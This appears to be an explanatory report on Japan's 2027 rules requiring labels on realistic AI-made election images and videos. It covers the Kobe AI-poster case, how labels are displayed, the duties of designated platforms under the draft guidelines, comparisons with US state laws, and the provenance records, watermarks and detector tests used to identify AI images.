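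Kansai TV (関西テレビ) reported after the vote that the commission suspected at least four posters used AI. One showed a man with tattooed arms, and others showed handsome older men beside simple messages. An official who had met one of the candidates, Hiroyoshi Hara, said the man on Hara's poster was someone else.

Hikoharu Konishi, a former member of the Hyogo prefectural assembly, or his secretary had filed the papers for all four candidates. The commission asked Konishi to have the candidates come to city hall or send copies of their identity documents, and he replied that he found the exchange unpleasant. On the last day of the campaign, a reporter asked him whether one of the posters showed the candidate. He said it was AI and that the faces of all four were "images", meaning illustrative pictures rather than portraits.

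The commission did not order anyone to take the posters down. According to a leaflet from the internal affairs ministry, posters on official boards have had to show the candidate's name clearly since May 2025, and they may not damage other people's reputations, offend public morals or advertise products. No rule requires a poster to show the candidate's own face. An official told 関西テレビ that, given freedom of expression and political activity, the commission could not demand that a photograph be removed as inappropriate.

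The city pays for candidates' posters, up to about 610,000 yen per candidate in this election, and some people suspected that the subsidy was the real purpose. Konishi answered that the candidates had followed the election law and that what the printing contractor did was a separate matter. All four lost but won enough votes to recover their deposits of 300,000 yen.

The new rules could not have applied, because 神戸新聞 put the official announcement on 8 November 2026, almost four months too early. If a candidate used the same posters in April 2027, the six questions would give these answers:

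1. The posters carry images.
2. AI made them, as Konishi acknowledged. Without his statement this would have been harder to establish.
3. The exemption for minor alterations is not available, since he described the faces as AI images and not as retouched photographs of the candidates.
4. People could probably mistake at least some of them for photographs, though this is open to dispute.
5. They are campaign material.
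6. Nobody distributes a poster online by fixing it to a board, so no label is needed.

Only the fourth answer is difficult. According to News On Japan's *AI-Generated Election Posters Spark Controversy in Japan*, some people thought the faces looked like illustrations, and one resident said she found them so obviously artificial that she did not read the details. This is some evidence for the exemption. But voters expect an election poster to show a photograph of the candidate, and the commission could be sure about Hara's poster only because an official knew him, so it would be hard to argue that there was no risk of a mistake.

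If one of the candidates posted his poster on X during the campaign, the sixth answer would change and he would probably have to label it. A resident who posted a photo of the same poster to ask who the man was, without trying to influence the vote, would not have to. Even with a correct label, voters would learn only that AI had made the face, not that the candidate looked completely different, and he could still use the image.

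## Showing the label so that viewers see it

When a post needs a label, Article 142-5 of the amending act requires the person who distributes it to make sure that the fact that AI created or altered the image or video is "correctly displayed" (正しく表示) on the recipient's screen. The article sets no wording, size, position or duration for the notice. The ministry's one-page summary repeats the duty without specifying a format.

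*選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案 収益化停止やAI画像の警告表示 総務省が意見募集* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that experts at one of the ministry's study groups pointed out that the article does not specify how to show the notice. The draft guidelines of October 2026 do little to clarify this. They recommend that large platforms build a function that makes it easy for users to label their posts, but each company decides which of the recommended measures to take. The ministry could still give examples of an adequate notice when it explains the act to the public before March.

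### What "correctly displayed" requires

The wording requires the notice to appear on a screen, so a voice saying "this video uses AI" is not enough. A television showing a YouTube video probably counts as such a screen, because the ministry's comparison of the old and new text shows that the election law treats input and output devices as part of the recipient's equipment.

The notice also has to mention AI. Japanese advertisements often carry the line 画像はイメージです, meaning that the picture is only illustrative. Viewers who read it know not to take the picture literally, but they can't tell whether it was made with AI or staged by a photographer with actors. The words "composite" and "dramatisation" have the same defect. A plain notice such as この映像はAIで作成しました ("We made this video with AI") states the required fact in a few words. For a real photograph that has been changed with AI, AIで加工しています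 ("altered with AI") is more accurate.

The rule is less clear on whether viewers must be able to notice the label. "Correctly" most naturally means "accurately", and the Diet took the phrase from the 2013 rule on contact details, where accuracy is the main concern. A misspelt e-mail address is useless, but someone who wants to complain will look for a correct one even in small type. An AI label is different because viewers who believe a video is real have no reason to look for one.

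The better argument is that a label in tiny grey letters does not satisfy the article. The article exempts images that nobody could mistake for real footage, so its purpose is evidently to prevent that mistake, and a label that viewers overlook cannot do so. A campaign could still argue that the label complies because it is true and on the screen, and that lawmakers could have written "clearly" or "conspicuously" but did not.

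Pennsylvania did include such a standard in a consumer advertising law enacted on 22 October 2026. According to 久遠 (2026), *ペンシルベニア州、AI生成広告の開示義務化法が成立 違反は罰金3000ドル*, advertisers who use AI-made or heavily AI-altered content that could mislead consumers must disclose it conspicuously and in the same medium as the advertisement. The meaning of "conspicuous" is also open to dispute, but someone objecting to a label in tiny grey letters could at least cite the requirement.

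### A label that is easy to miss

An accurate label can do little if it is hard to notice, as an American advertisement shows. On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, posted an 85-second video on X of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. He appeared to smile in front of the state flag and read out his old posts about race, religion and transgender people. AI had generated his face, body and voice. The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in the lower right corner, but they were small, faint and hard to notice, according to the technology writer Asa Okada's *中間選挙とメディアとAI* (2026).

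The text of the post made matters worse by introducing the video as "James Talarico, in his own words", although Okada writes that the script also included lines he had never spoken. The committee's spokesperson defended the video by saying that the source material was Talarico's own words. A viewer who noticed the label would have learned that a computer had made the pictures, but could still have believed that every sentence was a quotation.

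If a Japanese party posted a similar video of a rival in April 2027, the label would be true and in the picture, so the party would comply with Article 142-5 on the narrow reading of "correctly displayed". The invented lines would be a separate problem under the act's ban on falsehoods about candidates.

The position of the label matters as well as its size. TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts place buttons over the right side of a vertical video and the account name and caption over the bottom. These can cover a label in the lower right corner, even if it was legible in the editing software.

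### Four ways to label a post

A person can write the notice in the picture or in the text of the post, turn on the platform's AI-content switch, or rely on a provenance record, which is signed data attached to the file that records how it was made and edited. These methods differ most in what happens to the notice when other people copy the post.

| Method | Do viewers see it? | After a crop or a screenshot of the picture | After a repost | Does it seem to meet the law? |
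| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text inside the picture | Yes, if it is large enough and stays up long enough | Stays, unless someone crops it out | Stays, even in a downloaded copy | Yes, if people can read it |
| Text in the post | Usually, unless the app hides it behind "more" | Disappears | Stays with the repost button, but not in a new upload | Probably, if it is visible beside the picture |
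| Platform's switch | Depends on the platform and the device | Disappears | Usually stays with the repost button, but may not in a new upload | Probably, if the label mentions AI and needs no tap |
| Provenance record alone | Only if the app turns it into a visible label | Disappears | Often lost when someone uploads a new copy | No, unless the app shows it |

A label written inside the picture is the most reliable kind because it stays with the image when people share it. Anyone can still crop a strip off the bottom of the frame or cover it with a sticker, but removing a notice from the middle of the picture takes more work and is more likely to leave traces.

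Text in the post is easier to write and has room for detail, such as which of four photographs AI altered. It has to be in the original post, because people who see only that post will miss a notice added later in a reply. They will also miss a general statement on the account's profile that "some images use AI", and in any case the article requires a notice about the particular image.

In private messages, the picture and the text separate even more easily. On LINE, Japan's most popular messaging app, people usually send a picture and a comment as two messages, and a recipient can forward the picture without the comment. In an e-mail, a sentence directly above the picture is fairly likely to stay with it, but people may save an attached picture and pass it on by itself.

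A provenance record inside the file has the opposite weakness, because software may be able to read it but viewers see it only if their app displays it. A campaign that relies on one therefore depends on every app its viewers use. It is still worth leaving the record in the file, because it may lead a platform to add a visible label and can help others check where the picture came from.

### The platforms' own switches

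The large video and social media services already have rules about AI content, and some of those rules are older than Japan's act. The companies wrote the rules for users worldwide, and the rules do not match Article 142-5 exactly.

In March 2024, YouTube began asking uploaders to declare realistic content that they had altered or generated. It puts a label in the video's expanded description and, for sensitive subjects such as elections, a more prominent one on the player. The label it introduced then reads "Altered or synthetic content". An editor can alter or synthesise a scene without AI, so the label, read strictly, does not meet the Japanese election law's requirement to state that AI was used. A line of text in the video saying so would fix this.

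TikTok requires a label on realistic AI-made images, video and audio, and its switch adds the words "AI-generated" to the post. That label is much closer to the Japanese wording. TikTok's requirement also covers audio, which the Japanese rule does not.

Under the policy Meta adopted in 2024, Facebook and Instagram users must label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not still images, which Japan's rule covers. A candidate who posts an AI-made photograph of a packed hall could comply with Instagram's rule and break Japan's. Meta's label, "AI info", is also vague until someone taps it, and later that year Meta moved it into the post's menu for content that people had only edited with AI. A notice that viewers have to open a menu to find is unlikely to count as "correctly displayed".

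In March 2026, X announced a rule that suspends payments to creators who post AI videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they are AI-made. The rule does not cover elections. The safest choice on X is to put the label as text in the picture, because people scroll through posts quickly and often see them as screenshots on other services.

Google's AI labels for advertisements, introduced in July 2026, have a smaller role in Japan than in the United States because Japan's election law limits paid campaign advertising. They could still be useful for the advertisements that parties are allowed to buy.

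Using any of these switches leaves the duty with the person who posts the video and does not shift it to the platform. If a campaign turns one on and the label fails to appear on some phones, the campaign is still the distributor. Platforms also redesign their labels often. A campaign can check that the label appears by uploading the video privately and viewing it on an ordinary phone, on a computer and in the television app. The upload should stay private until the campaign period opens.

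### Utah's more detailed rule

Utah's 2024 election law includes requirements that Japan's could have included. It prescribes the words of the notice and requires people to embed a provenance record in the file, as 日本時事新聞 noted in connection with the study group's criticism. The notice on a video must also be legible and stay on screen throughout each AI-made part.

| | Japan, from 1 March 2027 | Utah |
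| --- | --- | --- |
| Words of the notice | Any words that state the fact | Prescribed |
| Time on screen | Not specified | Throughout each AI-made part |
| Legibility | "Correctly displayed" | Legible text |
| Provenance record | Not required | Required in online material |

With fixed wording, a campaign knows when it has done enough, an official can check a video in seconds, and viewers who see the same sentence repeatedly learn what it means. The rule on how long the label must stay on screen is probably the most valuable part, because it prevents campaigns from flashing the label briefly at the end.

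The provenance requirement would be harder to bring to Japan. A professional campaign could embed a signed record and check that it had survived an upload, but the Japanese duty applies to any voter with a phone, and many voters would not know how to do either. If the ministry wanted to borrow from Utah without asking the Diet for another amendment, it could publish a model sentence and recommend keeping it on screen throughout the AI-made scene. The recommendation would not be binding, but honest users could copy the sentence.

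Utah's legislators are looking to put further limits on AI in campaigns in the 2027 session, according to Rikard-Bell (2026), in *It's too late for the midterms*.

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 American states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, of which 28 required disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibited certain deepfakes even with a warning. In many of the disclosure states, a fabricated advertisement can stay in circulation as long as it carries a notice. The quality of the notice matters there because it is the only protection the law gives viewers.

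Campaigns often add no notice at all. Okada describes a count by three political scientists in which trained students judged advertisements one by one. By early October 2026, the researchers had found about 170 that appeared to use AI, in 35 states and with total spending of about $80 million. Only 31% disclosed this, and these accounted for 22% of the spending, so the advertisements that disclosed AI use had less spent on them on average. The disclosure rate was 29% in states with an AI law and 32% in states without one.

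That comparison does not fairly test any particular wording, because state laws differ in which advertisements they cover, some of the unlabelled ones may have been exempt, and the students could count only the AI they recognised. A later tally by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had reached 289 AI-made or AI-altered advertisements by 29 October. Furuta (2026), in *AI汚泥の氾濫は米中間選挙を動かしたのか*, reported that the project thought the true number was higher, partly because so many advertisements carried no notice. Still, the figures do not support the idea that passing a disclosure law is enough to make labels common.

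### A 30-second video, labelled well and badly

Suppose a candidate for a city assembly posts a vertical 30-second video on 19 April 2027, during the campaign period. The first 12 seconds are camera footage of her speaking outside the station. From second 12 to second 18, a realistic AI-made scene shows the shopping street under a metre of water. The last 12 seconds are camera footage of her asking people to vote for her and for better drains.

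| | Labelled well | Labelled badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During the flood | この場面はAIで作成 ("AI made this scene"), white on a dark band across the upper part of the picture, for all six seconds | Nothing |
| At the end | Nothing more needed | "AI" in pale grey in the lower right corner, for one second |
| Text of the post | First line: "The flood scene (0:12–0:18) was made with AI" | "#AI" as the last of nine hashtags, behind "more" |
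| Platform's switch | On | Off |
| Preview image | The candidate at the station | The flood, with no notice |

The good version takes her a few minutes of editing. The letters should be large enough to read on a phone. If their height is a twentieth of the picture's width, they are about 3.5 mm high on a screen 7 cm wide, roughly the size of a newspaper subheading. The band should sit below the app's own controls and well inside the frame, so that cropping it off would also remove part of the street.

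If a supporter cuts out the six seconds of flood and posts them alone, only the clip from the good version still carries the notice. The same is true of a screenshot taken at second 15. Someone who swipes away at second 20, which is quite normal for a short video, has seen all of the flood but, in the bad version, no notice.

The candidate with the bad version could make only a weak claim that she had displayed the fact of AI use on the screen. A bare "AI" appears at second 29 over real footage of her, so viewers cannot tell that it refers to the flood, and the notice is arguably not "correct" even in the narrow sense. The preview image weakens her claim further because it has no label and many people will scroll past it without playing the video.

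She could also be too cautious. If she showed "This video was made with AI" for all 30 seconds, nobody would miss it, but some viewers would conclude that AI had made her speech as well. The notice would be wrong for 24 of the 30 seconds. "This video includes a scene made with AI" would be true throughout, and she could still show the more specific notice during the flood scene.

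## What large platforms must do

A person who posts a realistic AI video during a campaign must label it, but the platform that carries the video doesn't have to. Article 27-2, which the amending act adds to the platform law, gives the largest platforms a separate, looser duty. From 1 March 2027 they must take "necessary measures" to reduce the harm from illegal, false or distorted election information, and publish an account of those measures every year. Each company chooses its own measures. The internal affairs ministry can enforce the duty to publish, but it cannot penalise a company for choosing weak measures.

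### What Article 27-2 covers

In the amending act, Article 27-2 lists illegal information, false information and information that distorts facts, "and other" information that could damage the fairness of an election. In Japanese legal drafting, "and other" (その他の) normally makes the earlier items examples of the last one, so the test is whether the information could damage an election's fairness.

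That test applies whether or not anyone used AI. Article 27-2 can cover a typed rumour about a candidate's health or a cloned voice without pictures, although neither needs an AI label. The article would have covered much of what circulated in Hyogo in 2024.

An AI picture with no label is a harder case. Posting it breaks the election law, so the picture is arguably illegal information even if everything it shows is true. But a missing label on a realistic AI picture of a park poses little threat to an election.

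Companies have to reduce the "adverse effects" of harmful information, which they can do without removing it. They might show official information beside a false post, recommend the post to fewer people or stop paying its author. The measures must also suit the characteristics of the service. People use pixiv mainly to share illustrations, so its operator can reasonably do less about fake news footage than YouTube's can.

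### The 13 designated platforms

The duty applies only to operators that the minister has designated under Article 20 of the platform law. One criterion is how many people post on the service in a month, according to the ministry's draft guideline on designated operators' duties. The law excludes types of service that are unlikely to lead to violations of people's rights.

These criteria reflect the law's original purpose of dealing with defamation and other illegal or harmful content. According to ministry slides from November 2024, designated operators must publish a procedure for removal requests, appoint people with enough expertise to judge them, and normally reply within a set period. They must also publish their removal standards and notify people whose posts they take down.

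From March, the amending act also lets the minister consider the need for the new election measures when deciding on designations, so a service could qualify mainly because of its role in elections.

The minister designated nine operators in April and May 2025, and the ministry's announcement of 31 August 2026 added four more, for a total of 13. In October 2026 Furuta gave the correct total, but 春夏冬 gave nine. The software engineer 若杉尚 (2026) listed the services of the first nine in *情報流通プラットフォーム対処法に関する各社報告*.

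| Operator | Designated services | Designated in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | YouTube | April 2025 |
| LINE Yahoo | Yahoo! Chiebukuro, Yahoo! Finance, LINE OpenChat, LINE VOOM | April 2025 |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | April 2025 |
| TikTok | TikTok, TikTok Lite | April 2025 |
| X | X | April 2025 |
| Dwango | Niconico | May 2025 |
| CyberAgent | Ameba Blog | May 2025 |
| 湘南西武ホーム | Bakusai.com | May 2025 |
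| Pinterest | Pinterest | May 2025 |
| ジェイスクエアード | Girls Channel | August 2026 |
| pixiv | pixiv | August 2026 |
| note | note | August 2026 |
| An individual | 好き嫌い.com | August 2026 |

The minister designated all 13 before the election duty took effect. KAI-YOU's *総務省が「好き嫌いドットコム」「pixiv」「note」を情プラ法対象に指定* (2026) presented the August additions as a step against online abuse and did not mention elections in its headline. But the amending act gives all 13 the new duty, so the individual who runs 好き嫌い.com will have the same basic obligation as Google.

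The list includes LINE's open chat rooms but not its ordinary private chats, and YouTube but not Google Search. It also omits e-mail services and AI image generators, so an e-mail provider has no duty under Article 27-2 even when its users have to label what they send. The draft guidelines express only a hope that operators outside the list will take similar measures.

### The nine areas of suggested measures

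The draft guidelines, published on 23 October 2026, give examples of suitable measures in nine areas, which 春夏冬 set out.

| Area | Examples in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Staffing | More staff during and around elections, including legal experts |
| Removal | Deleting posts or suspending accounts under the platform's own terms, after a complaint or the platform's own detection |
| Payments to posters | Stricter entry conditions, a notice that a poster earns money, changes to pay-per-view schemes, suspension of payments |
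| AI-generated content | Usage rules, a labelling function, the platform's own detection and warnings |
| Information about posters | An "identity verified" mark and the poster's country or region |
| Ranking and display | Prominence for official information, lower ranking for false information, warnings on posts that fact-checkers rate as probably false |
| Artificial amplification | Finding mass posting by software or large numbers of devices, then suspending the accounts or deleting the posts |
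| Cooperation | Sharing information with election authorities and fact-checkers, and a contact point for candidates and parties |
| Analysis | Studying the situation with academics and private research institutes |

The suggestions on payments take up an idea that Taku Yamazoe of the Communist Party raised in the upper house committee. Under the draft, a platform that pays people according to how many views their posts get should revise its conditions where necessary to weaken the financial incentive to post or spread harmful election information. This could reduce false posts made for money, whether or not they involve AI, but it would do little to deter committed supporters or campaign volunteers.

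Some of the other measures could be less effective in short campaigns. Candidates for town and village offices have only five days to campaign in April 2027, so a fact-check that takes three days would leave little time for a warning to have an effect. A platform can prepare in advance to display the official election bulletin, which carries the candidates' own statements, in a prominent place, because this does not depend on a ruling about any particular post.

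Showing a user's country or region may help voters notice a foreign account posing as a local resident. But a user's location doesn't show whether a post is true, and Japanese citizens abroad may have good reasons to discuss an election at home.

### AI rules, labels and warnings

The suggestions on AI-generated content support the labelling duty in Article 142-5, but they do not simply repeat it.

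One suggestion is that platforms write rules for using AI-generated content. Their terms can cover content that the election law leaves out, for example by requiring a label on a cloned voice or on a fake attack video posted the day before the official announcement. Platforms can also punish violations, such as by suspending an account, whereas the legal labelling duty has no penalty. These terms are private rules, so a post can break them without breaking the law.

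A second suggestion is a function that makes it easy for people to state that AI made the content they post. YouTube, TikTok and Meta already have similar functions, though not all of them match the Japanese rule. The function matters most to ordinary voters, who can press a button when they upload a video even if they have never added text to one.

Under the draft's most ambitious suggestion, platforms would detect unlabelled AI-made material themselves and warn users if it could damage an election's fairness, for instance because it contains false information about a candidate. This is narrower than the posters' own duty.

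| | Poster's label | Platform's warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Legal duty without a penalty | Suggestion |
| Content | Realistic AI images and video in campaign or opposing material | AI-made material that could damage an election's fairness |
| Does it matter whether the content is false? | No | Often |
| Who decides | The person who posts | The company |

The unlabelled copy of the AI video of elderly women praising Sanae Takaichi shows how the duties of uploaders and platforms can differ. A person who uploaded it to win votes would have to label it. It is less clear that the platform should add a warning, because the video may have contained no false statement about her. A cautious company might accept the argument that fake supporters distort the facts by exaggerating a politician's popularity, while another might see the video as ordinary campaign enthusiasm.

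A platform that follows this suggestion must judge whether AI made the material, which software cannot always detect reliably, and whether the material could damage an election's fairness. Judging fairness often requires local knowledge. A moderator in Tokyo or Singapore may not know whether a candidate for a town council promised to close the library. With about 1,000 elections expected in April 2027, the draft's suggested contact points for candidates and parties could be as useful as detection software, because the people in a video usually know whether it is genuine.

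Labelling mistakes could harm candidates too. If a platform put an AI warning on a genuine recording of a mayor taking a bribe, the warning would help him dismiss the evidence. A cautious warning, such as "This video may have been made with AI", would reduce the damage but tell viewers less.

#### An unlabelled fake, step by step

Suppose that on 3 April 2027, during the campaigns for governor, someone uploads a realistic AI video to YouTube in which a candidate pockets an envelope of cash. The video has no label, and its purpose is to make her lose.

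The uploader has broken the labelling duty. YouTube's general duty to reduce harm also applies, because the video contains false information about a candidate. Following the draft, YouTube could put a warning on the video, recommend it less often, stop any payments to the channel and show the candidate's official site nearby. It could also remove the video if it broke YouTube's terms. But Article 27-2 does not require YouTube to take any of these steps for this particular video, and the minister cannot order it to.

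If the video defames the candidate, she can also use the removal procedure that the platform law already requires YouTube to provide, and YouTube must normally tell her its decision within the set period. That procedure protects her personal rights and would exist without the election amendment.

### What is binding and what happens after a failure

Article 27-2 is worded as an obligation, but the enforceable part concerns publication. 春夏冬 reports that lawmakers exempted the measures themselves from orders and penalties, so under the draft guidelines the ministry should be careful even about investigating individual measures or giving guidance on them.

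| What a designated platform might fail to do | Is it binding? | Possible consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take necessary measures of some kind | Yes | No order or penalty |
| Adopt a particular measure from the nine areas | No | None |
| Act against a particular post | No | None under Article 27-2 |
| Publish the yearly account properly | Yes | A recommendation, then an order, then penalties for breaking the order |
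| Answer truthfully when the minister requests a report on its compliance with the publication duty | Yes | A fine of up to 500,000 yen |

If a company misses the yearly publication, the minister first recommends that it correct the breach. If the company refuses without a good reason, the minister can issue an order. A person who breaks the order faces up to one year's imprisonment or a fine of up to 1 million yen, and the company faces a fine of up to 100 million yen.

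A platform that took almost no measures would fail in its main duty, but it would face no penalty if it admitted this in a complete report. Refusing to publish a report could eventually bring the largest fine in the scheme, even for a platform that had worked hard. The scheme therefore relies mainly on publicity to make companies act.

In September 2026 Yoshimasa Hayashi, then the internal affairs minister, also put some informal pressure on large platforms, calling false election information a serious problem and saying he expected them to respond appropriately even before the March start date.

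### Why the draft does not list harmful information

The draft gives many examples of measures but avoids examples of the information they should target. According to 春夏冬, the ministry's reasons are that readers might assume anything missing from a list was acceptable, and that companies might treat the list as a request to act against everything on it, which could lead to excessive removal.

The closest thing to an example comes from the Diet's debates. According to the draft, malicious abuse of a candidate, including a sitting politician, "could be included" if false or distorted facts put the election's fairness at risk. Harsh criticism alone would not fit that description.

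The ministry's caution is reasonable, since a minister who listed forbidden political claims would have power over his opponents' campaigns. But Kazunori Kawamura objects that platforms have no standard for what counts as false, and the ministry's caution doesn't address this. Each company still has to set its own standard, and these standards may differ.

Large platforms already differ on defamation, where Japanese courts have had decades to develop the law. The ministry put questions to Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta, TikTok and X for a study group meeting on 15 October 2026. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *名誉毀損の削除、SNS大手5社の答えに差* that their written answers on removing defamatory posts varied, and that X pointed to the judgment of the courts. A candidate who complains to several services about the same video may therefore get different results, and a court is unlikely to rule within a campaign of nine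 or even 17 days.

Removing posts is one of the nine suggested areas, but the draft treats it with particular caution. Under the draft, it is inappropriate to remove posts without good reason when another measure would be enough, because this could restrict expression too much. Platforms should also avoid treating particular users or opinions differently without reasonable grounds. The draft calls it desirable for platforms to publish their criteria in advance and to tell affected posters what they did and why.

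The platform law already requires platforms to notify users after removing their content. The draft advises platforms to also notify people whose posts receive a warning or whose payments stop. This would help a small campaign, which might otherwise not know why its audience had suddenly shrunk.

### The consultation on the draft

The ministry took public comments on the guidelines, and on a related change to its regulations, from 24 October to 24 November 2026. No result or final text had appeared by early December, so the nine areas remain proposals and the ministry could still change them.

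Both texts are due to take effect on 1 March 2027. A late final version would leave companies little time before the governors' campaigns open on 25 March. Companies can write new terms fairly quickly, but building a labelling function or hiring people with legal expertise takes longer. The ministry plans to revise the guidelines as technology and election campaigning change, based on what the cross-party council agrees.

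### The yearly reports

The proposed regulations would require each platform to publish its specific measures and their results on a standard form. The company would state which of the nine areas each measure belongs to and describe the results in words and numbers. The draft recommends figures wherever possible. Companies would also have to assess their own work "as critically and objectively as possible".

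A common form should make platforms' reports easier to compare, but only to a degree. If one platform reports 10,000 AI warnings and another reports 500, the first may have worked harder, or it may have had more AI videos, a broader definition of harmful material or software that raised more false alarms. Readers would also need to know how many posts each company examined, how many warnings were wrong and how many people saw each post before its warning appeared. The form's broad wording allows platforms to include these figures but does not clearly require them.

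By early June 2026, the first nine designated companies had reportedly all published their first reports under the existing rules. TikTok's covered fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026. If companies keep to that cycle, reports published in spring 2027 will cover at most the first month of the new duty. They may not report on the April 2027 elections until spring 2028, more than a year after the governors' campaigns begin.

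Even finding the reports can take some effort. When 若杉 gathered links to the first set, he found a transparency page for Pinterest but could not tell whether it was meant to satisfy the Japanese law.

A dispute over fraudulent advertising suggests that companies may also publish less than the ministry hopes. In November 2026 日本時事新聞 reported that four large platforms had disclosed too little about removing investment scam advertisements that impersonated celebrities. Hisayuki Fujii, Hayashi's successor, said the ministry would keep encouraging them to improve voluntarily. Those disclosures fall outside the election rules, but some of the same companies are likely to be filling in the new form.

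### Whether outsiders can check the reports

Furuta broadly supports the draft guidelines but objects that nobody outside the companies can verify the results. A platform can count the accounts it stopped paying, but he argues that this does not show whether what voters saw changed, and that no answer will be credible unless a third party can examine the data.

The study of YouTube during the Okinawa governor's election shows how outside analysis can add to a platform's own reporting. The two main candidates' official accounts received 1.5% of views, or under 3 million, while videos from everyone else received about 180 million. Readers would not have learned this if YouTube had reported only how many election videos it removed.

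The study also relied on reporters, who divided up the 100 most-viewed videos and watched them to judge how each one treated the candidates. This covered only about one in eighty of the 7,819 videos, but the most popular ones matter more than the rest. Before-and-after counts of this kind could help show whether suspending payments or adding warnings changed what people watched, which a company's tally of its own actions cannot show alone.

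Researchers would find it hard to repeat the exercise on every service. TikTok told the ministry in written answers in October that its research tool was available in the United States, Europe and Brazil but not yet in Japan. X pointed to its paid data service and the published data from Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to posts. The Community Notes data can show which posts drew corrections, but not how far all the uncorrected ones spread. Furuta considers these options inadequate. Yuya Shibuya, who helped collect the Okinawa data, told him the greatest danger was that nobody would be able to understand what was happening.

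The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal right to access platform data, which Japan's platform law does not. But researchers have not always received the data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine was well over a hundred times the maximum for a company that defies a publication order in Japan.

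Furuta accepts that strict state rules could discourage legitimate speech, and he does not propose that the government decide what is true. He argues for access to platform data because both sides of the debate need it. People who fear censorship could use it to look for unjustified removals and warnings, and people who want tougher rules could use it to show that voluntary measures had failed.

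## Telling whether an unlabelled image was made with AI

A platform that wants to warn users about unlabelled AI material, as the draft guidelines suggest, must first identify it. Fact-checkers and rival campaigns need to do the same. They can look for a provenance record or a watermark, run a detector, or check a picture's source, place and time, as journalists did long before AI.

| Evidence | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
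| --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance record | A particular company or device signed this history of the file | Almost everything, since many files have no record |
| Watermark | A participating AI tool made or edited the file | Another tool may have made it, or the signal may be lost |
| Detector | The program estimates that AI was probably involved | The program may have missed it |
| Ordinary checking | Where the picture came from, or whether the event happened | A real picture may be impossible to place |

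### Provenance records

Most provenance records follow an industry standard called C2PA, and companies usually call them Content Credentials. They work in four steps:

1. A camera or AI tool writes down what produced the file and when.
2. It signs this information with a cryptographic key, which ties the record to that file.
3. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own changes to the history and signs again.
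4. A checking tool reads the history and tests the signatures. The test fails if someone has altered the signed content without a new signature.

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that the same technology covers AI and non-AI content, so a record can also help show that a photograph is real. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach a record to every picture taken with the built-in camera app, according to 9to5Google. If a volunteer photographs a candidate's rallies with one of these phones and keeps the original files, the campaign has good evidence against anyone who later calls the pictures fake.

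A valid record doesn't show that a picture is truthful, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene just as it signs any other. A missing record proves very little, because many devices never attach one and ordinary copying can remove it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives the risk of losing the record as the reason for adding a watermark as well.

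Platforms are well placed to use these records because they receive files directly from uploaders and can turn the records into visible labels. But in May 2026, Indicator, a newsletter that investigates online deception, judged that platforms had not lived up to their promises to label synthetic content.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture itself. With SynthID, which Google developed and OpenAI adopted for images in May 2026, the AI tool adds a pattern to the image that people cannot see but detection software can later check for. Google designed the pattern to survive cropping, filters and compression, according to Furuta. It can therefore outlast a provenance record, although it carries much less information.

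Since 7 October 2026 anyone has been able to check an image or video at SynthID.com. According to Novak's *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (2026), the site recognises only content made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Furuta adds that Apple is due to join. OpenAI's own checker handles still images and audio but not video, according to a guide from the European Broadcasting Union.

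A positive result is strong evidence that one of these tools made or edited the file, but not of how much the tool changed. Novak tested Google's chatbot Gemini on a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini said Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men, but Google's AI tools had generated the whole scene. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini whether a picture posted by the White House carried Google's watermark and got contradictory answers. A dedicated checker is a better choice than asking a chatbot to run the same check.

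A company's own detector can miss images made with its AI. On 2 August 2026 new rules in California and the European Union began requiring makers of generative AI tools to offer public detectors. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS then examined 13 companies and ran 243 tests. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image made with its own company's AI. A negative result from any of these tools doesn't show where an image came from, and OpenAI's detector gives no verdict on origin when it finds no signal.

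### How often detectors are wrong

Detection programs work without cooperation from the company that made the AI tool. Developers train a program on many camera pictures and AI-made ones to tell them apart by their visual features. The program then estimates the probability that AI was involved in a new picture, and the user chooses how high that probability must be to call the picture AI-made.

In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They used AI to make a light and a heavy edit of each of 15 authentic images related to the Iran war. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for instance by adding a missile strike. They counted any estimate of 50% or more as "AI".

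| Detector | Real images flagged, of 15 | Light edits flagged, of 15 | Heavy edits flagged, of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

NewsGuard reported Hive's last result as both nine images and 73.33%, which would be 11 images. With either figure, the two detectors that never flagged a real image missed more heavy edits than the other three. The five tools wrongly flagged real images in 10 of 75 checks, or 13.3%. Running several tools doesn't help much, because at least one disagreed with the rest on 35 of the 45 images.

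These samples are small. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of real photographs would make no mistakes on a set of 15 about one time in five, so Hive's and Sightengine's zero false alarms are encouraging but not conclusive. The test also included no fully AI-generated images, which may be easier to detect than edited ones.

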